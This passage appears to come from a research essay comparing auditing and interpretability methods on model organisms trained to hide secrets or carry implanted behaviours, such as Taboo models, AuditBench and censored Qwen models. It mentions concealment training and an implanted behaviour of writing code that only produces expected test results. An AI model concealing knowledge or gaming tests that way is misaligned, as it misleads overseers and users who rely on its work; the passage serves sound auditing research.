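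Concealment training can have the same effect. Prefill attacks did poorly on Taboo models, which Cywiński and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning that strongly suppressed one English word. The success rate rose notably when they asked for the word in another language, so the failure was due to a peculiarity of the model organism. Filling the context with examples may be a further exception, since it failed on the implanted secrets but was among the best methods on the censored models. However, the two studies used different examples.

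When an agent uses the method, the agent can also cause a failure. One AuditBench behaviour is cheating on programming problems by writing code that only produces the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

A failure is most informative when the experimenter has ruled out these explanations. The model should keep the original's abilities and be able to use the fact in several kinds of question, and another method should succeed on the same model. The logit lens result in AuditBench meets the last condition, because the lens gave little benefit even on SDF models, where text completion usually found the behaviour. This is reasonable evidence against the logit lens as an aid to that agent on prompts like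 those, though a better agent or a person might have been able to use the same output.

### What implanted facts are still good for

An experimenter who implants a fact knows the answer for certain. Casademunt and colleagues needed one language model to supply the facts and another to check them, and still couldn't be sure which ones the Qwen models knew. Anyone who has read about Tiananmen could also name some of the censored facts without the model's help, but few auditors would guess the implanted figure of 450°F.

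Benchmarks with implanted behaviours also allow controlled comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the same 14 behaviours with four recipes, so they could show that the value of white-box tools depends on the recipe. The same check can't be run on a commercial model's censorship, because nobody can retrain the model with different censorship data.

Tests on an implanted fact can show that a method works, that one version of it beats another on the same organism, or that a particular change in training defeats it. Results from a single organism are a weak basis for predicting success on ordinary knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many training configurations, since nobody knows which one best resembles future models. If a method leads across recipes that leave very different traces, salience is less likely to explain its lead. Success on censored knowledge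 would be further evidence against that explanation. Plain text completion comes closest to doing both so far, although much of its AuditBench score comes from SDF models, and it needed a helper model to beat chat on that benchmark.

Activation oracles would be a good candidate for the same double test. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours of computing time on H200 processors, so training one for Qwen3-32B should be feasible. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model whose activations it reads, and Casademunt and colleagues found that even ordinary chat fine-tuning can weaken censorship. The oracle might therefore answer from its own weights without using the activations. The experiment would need a control that asks the oracle the same questions with activations from an unrelated text, to show how much it can answer on its own.
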